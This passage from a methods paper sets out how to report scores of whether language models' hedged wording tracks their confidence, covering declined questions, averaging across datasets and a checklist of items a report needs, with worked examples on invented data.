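Conditional scores are less sensitive to declined questions. When Model B declined 100 of its 300 least confident answers, its MFG rose from 0.400 to 0.433, but its cMFG would stay at 0.50 if the declined answers were typical of their bin. If the model declined the ones it would have worded worst, cMFG would rise too.

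If a model declines different questions under two prompts, researchers can mostly correct for this by also comparing the prompts on the questions the model answered under both. If it declined 1% of the questions under one prompt and 10% under the other, at least 89% would remain. These scores cover only questions the model answered, so the report should still give the decline rates beside them.

Another option is to score the refusals. Gani and colleagues instruct their judge to give the maximum decisiveness rating to an answer that avoids the question, with "not enough information" rated 1.0. A model that always declined a question in the same way could therefore get a perfect score for it. This is defensible, since the refusal is both firm and consistent, but the result isn't comparable with one that leaves refusals out. They also average over "valid" traces, the number of which can differ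 between confidence estimators, and don't report how many they excluded.

### Several datasets

An average over datasets can depend heavily on a single dataset. In Liu and colleagues' work on metacognitive feedback, the original Qwen3-8B has an average cMFG* of 0.54 over ten datasets. Nine of its scores are between 0.53 and 0.63, but on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scores 0.07. Without ARC-Challenge, the average is 0.59.

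The outlier, ARC-Challenge, has a larger effect on comparisons. The *MetaFaith* prompt raised the ten-dataset average by 0.09, to 0.63, but raised the average over the other nine datasets by only 0.03. About two thirds of the improvement came from ARC-Challenge, where the score rose to 0.70.

A score of 0.07 is also strange in itself. For one-sentence answers, the model's wording would have to be at the opposite end of the scale from its confidence on nearly all the answers that carry weight. A histogram of confidence and decisiveness for that dataset would help show whether the model really behaved that way or something went wrong in the scoring.

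A report should also give scores for each dataset, because averages can hide where a method does better. Liu and colleagues report that their training method beat standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%, which matches the averages for Qwen3-8B, 0.83 with their method and 0.51 with the standard one. On PopQA, the dataset used for training, the scores were 0.85 and 0.75. On HaluEval, they were 0.82 and 0.20. Most of the advantage therefore comes from how well the training carries over to other kinds of question.

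The same happens with factual calibration. Xu and colleagues' best method averages a Brier score of 0.137 over four datasets, against 0.149 for the strongest existing method. It leads by 0.022 on each of two datasets and by 0.002 or less on the other two.

A researcher can pool all the answers and calculate one score instead of averaging the dataset scores. For MFG, this changes only how much weight each dataset gets. In Gani and colleagues' data, MuSR has 756 of the 4,689 examples, so it would count for 16% of a pooled mean and 20% of an average over five datasets. When every dataset has 1,000 scored answers, the two methods give the same MFG.

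A conditional score pooled over all answers can differ a great deal from the average of the per-dataset scores, even when the datasets are the same size. Suppose a model always uses D = 0.9 on an easy dataset and D = 0.1 on a hard one. In the easy set, 900 answers have C = 0.9 and 100 have C = 0.1. In the hard set, 100 answers have C = 0.9 and 900 have C = 0.1.

| | Score at C = 0.1 | Score at C = 0.9 | cMFG (two bins) |
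|---|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Hard dataset | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Both pooled | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The average over datasets is 0.60 and the pooled score is 0.92. The model hedges more on the harder kind of question, but its hedging doesn't vary with its confidence in the particular answer. These hedges are useful to someone who asks both kinds of question, so the pooled score is reasonable for them, but someone who asks only one kind gets the same hedge every time. Reporting each dataset separately serves both readers, so any measure of tracking should also be calculated within datasets.

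### A specification

The table lists what readers need from a report to interpret its summary scores. The last column shows whether each item comes from published advice or practice, or follows from the arithmetic in this and earlier sections.

| Item | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The question the figure answers | Model A leads Model C on average answers but trails it at every confidence level | Arithmetic |
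| MFG and a conditional score | Comparing them shows how much the mix of confidences matters | Advice from Gani and colleagues |
| Confidence histogram, counts per bin and support | 1,000 answers may be worth only 228, and one trace can stretch the support | Arithmetic; Gani and colleagues publish histograms |
| Number of bins, their edges and the rule for empty ones | Model D's cMFG is 0.40, 0.70 or 1.00, depending on the rule | Arithmetic; Gani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues describe the problem |
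| Score of the best constant wording | A fixed hedge can reach a cMFG of 0.75 | Arithmetic; Xu and colleagues give a constant's Brier score for one dataset |
| A measure of tracking, such as slope or rank correlation | Faithfulness scores mix tracking with overall level | Arithmetic; Gani and colleagues report rank correlations |
| The confidence estimator and its settings, with a second estimator if possible | Changing the estimator can reverse a ranking | Results and advice from Gani and colleagues |
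| Exclusions for each model and prompt, and scores on shared questions | Scores may otherwise cover different questions | Yona and colleagues report rates; the shared set follows from the arithmetic |
| Intervals from whole questions, paired where possible, with bins rebuilt | Steps are not independent, and a few traces can decide a score | Miller on grouping and pairing; arithmetic on rebuilding bins |
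| Results for each dataset | One dataset can supply most of a gain | Arithmetic on Liu and colleagues' results |

Most of these items fit in one table and a short note. Publishing a file with the question, C, D and F for every trace, and the step scores for long traces, would let readers calculate other summaries.

Here is the table for Models A and C. The standard errors assume a standard deviation of 0.2 within each confidence level, and the other values come directly from the invented data.

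| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at C = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 20, 30, 50, 200, 700 | 300, 250, 200, 150, 100 |
| MFG (standard error) | 0.806 (0.008) | 0.700 (0.008) |
| MFG of the best constant wording | 0.906 | 0.780 |
| cMFG (standard error) | 0.500 (0.013) | 0.750 (0.007) |
| cMFG of the best constant wording | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Effective number of answers for cMFG | 228 | 862 |
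| Slope of D on C | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average signed gap, D − C | +0.194 | +0.300 |

The note would say that cMFG uses five equal-width bins, none of them empty, that both models' confidences run from 0.1 to 0.9, and that there is one dataset with no exclusions. A real report would also name the confidence estimator, which is unnecessary here because both models' confidence is known exactly.

The unpaired 95% interval for Model A's lead in MFG is 0.084 to 0.128, and for Model C's lead in cMFG it is 0.22 to 0.28, so neither lead is plausibly due to chance.
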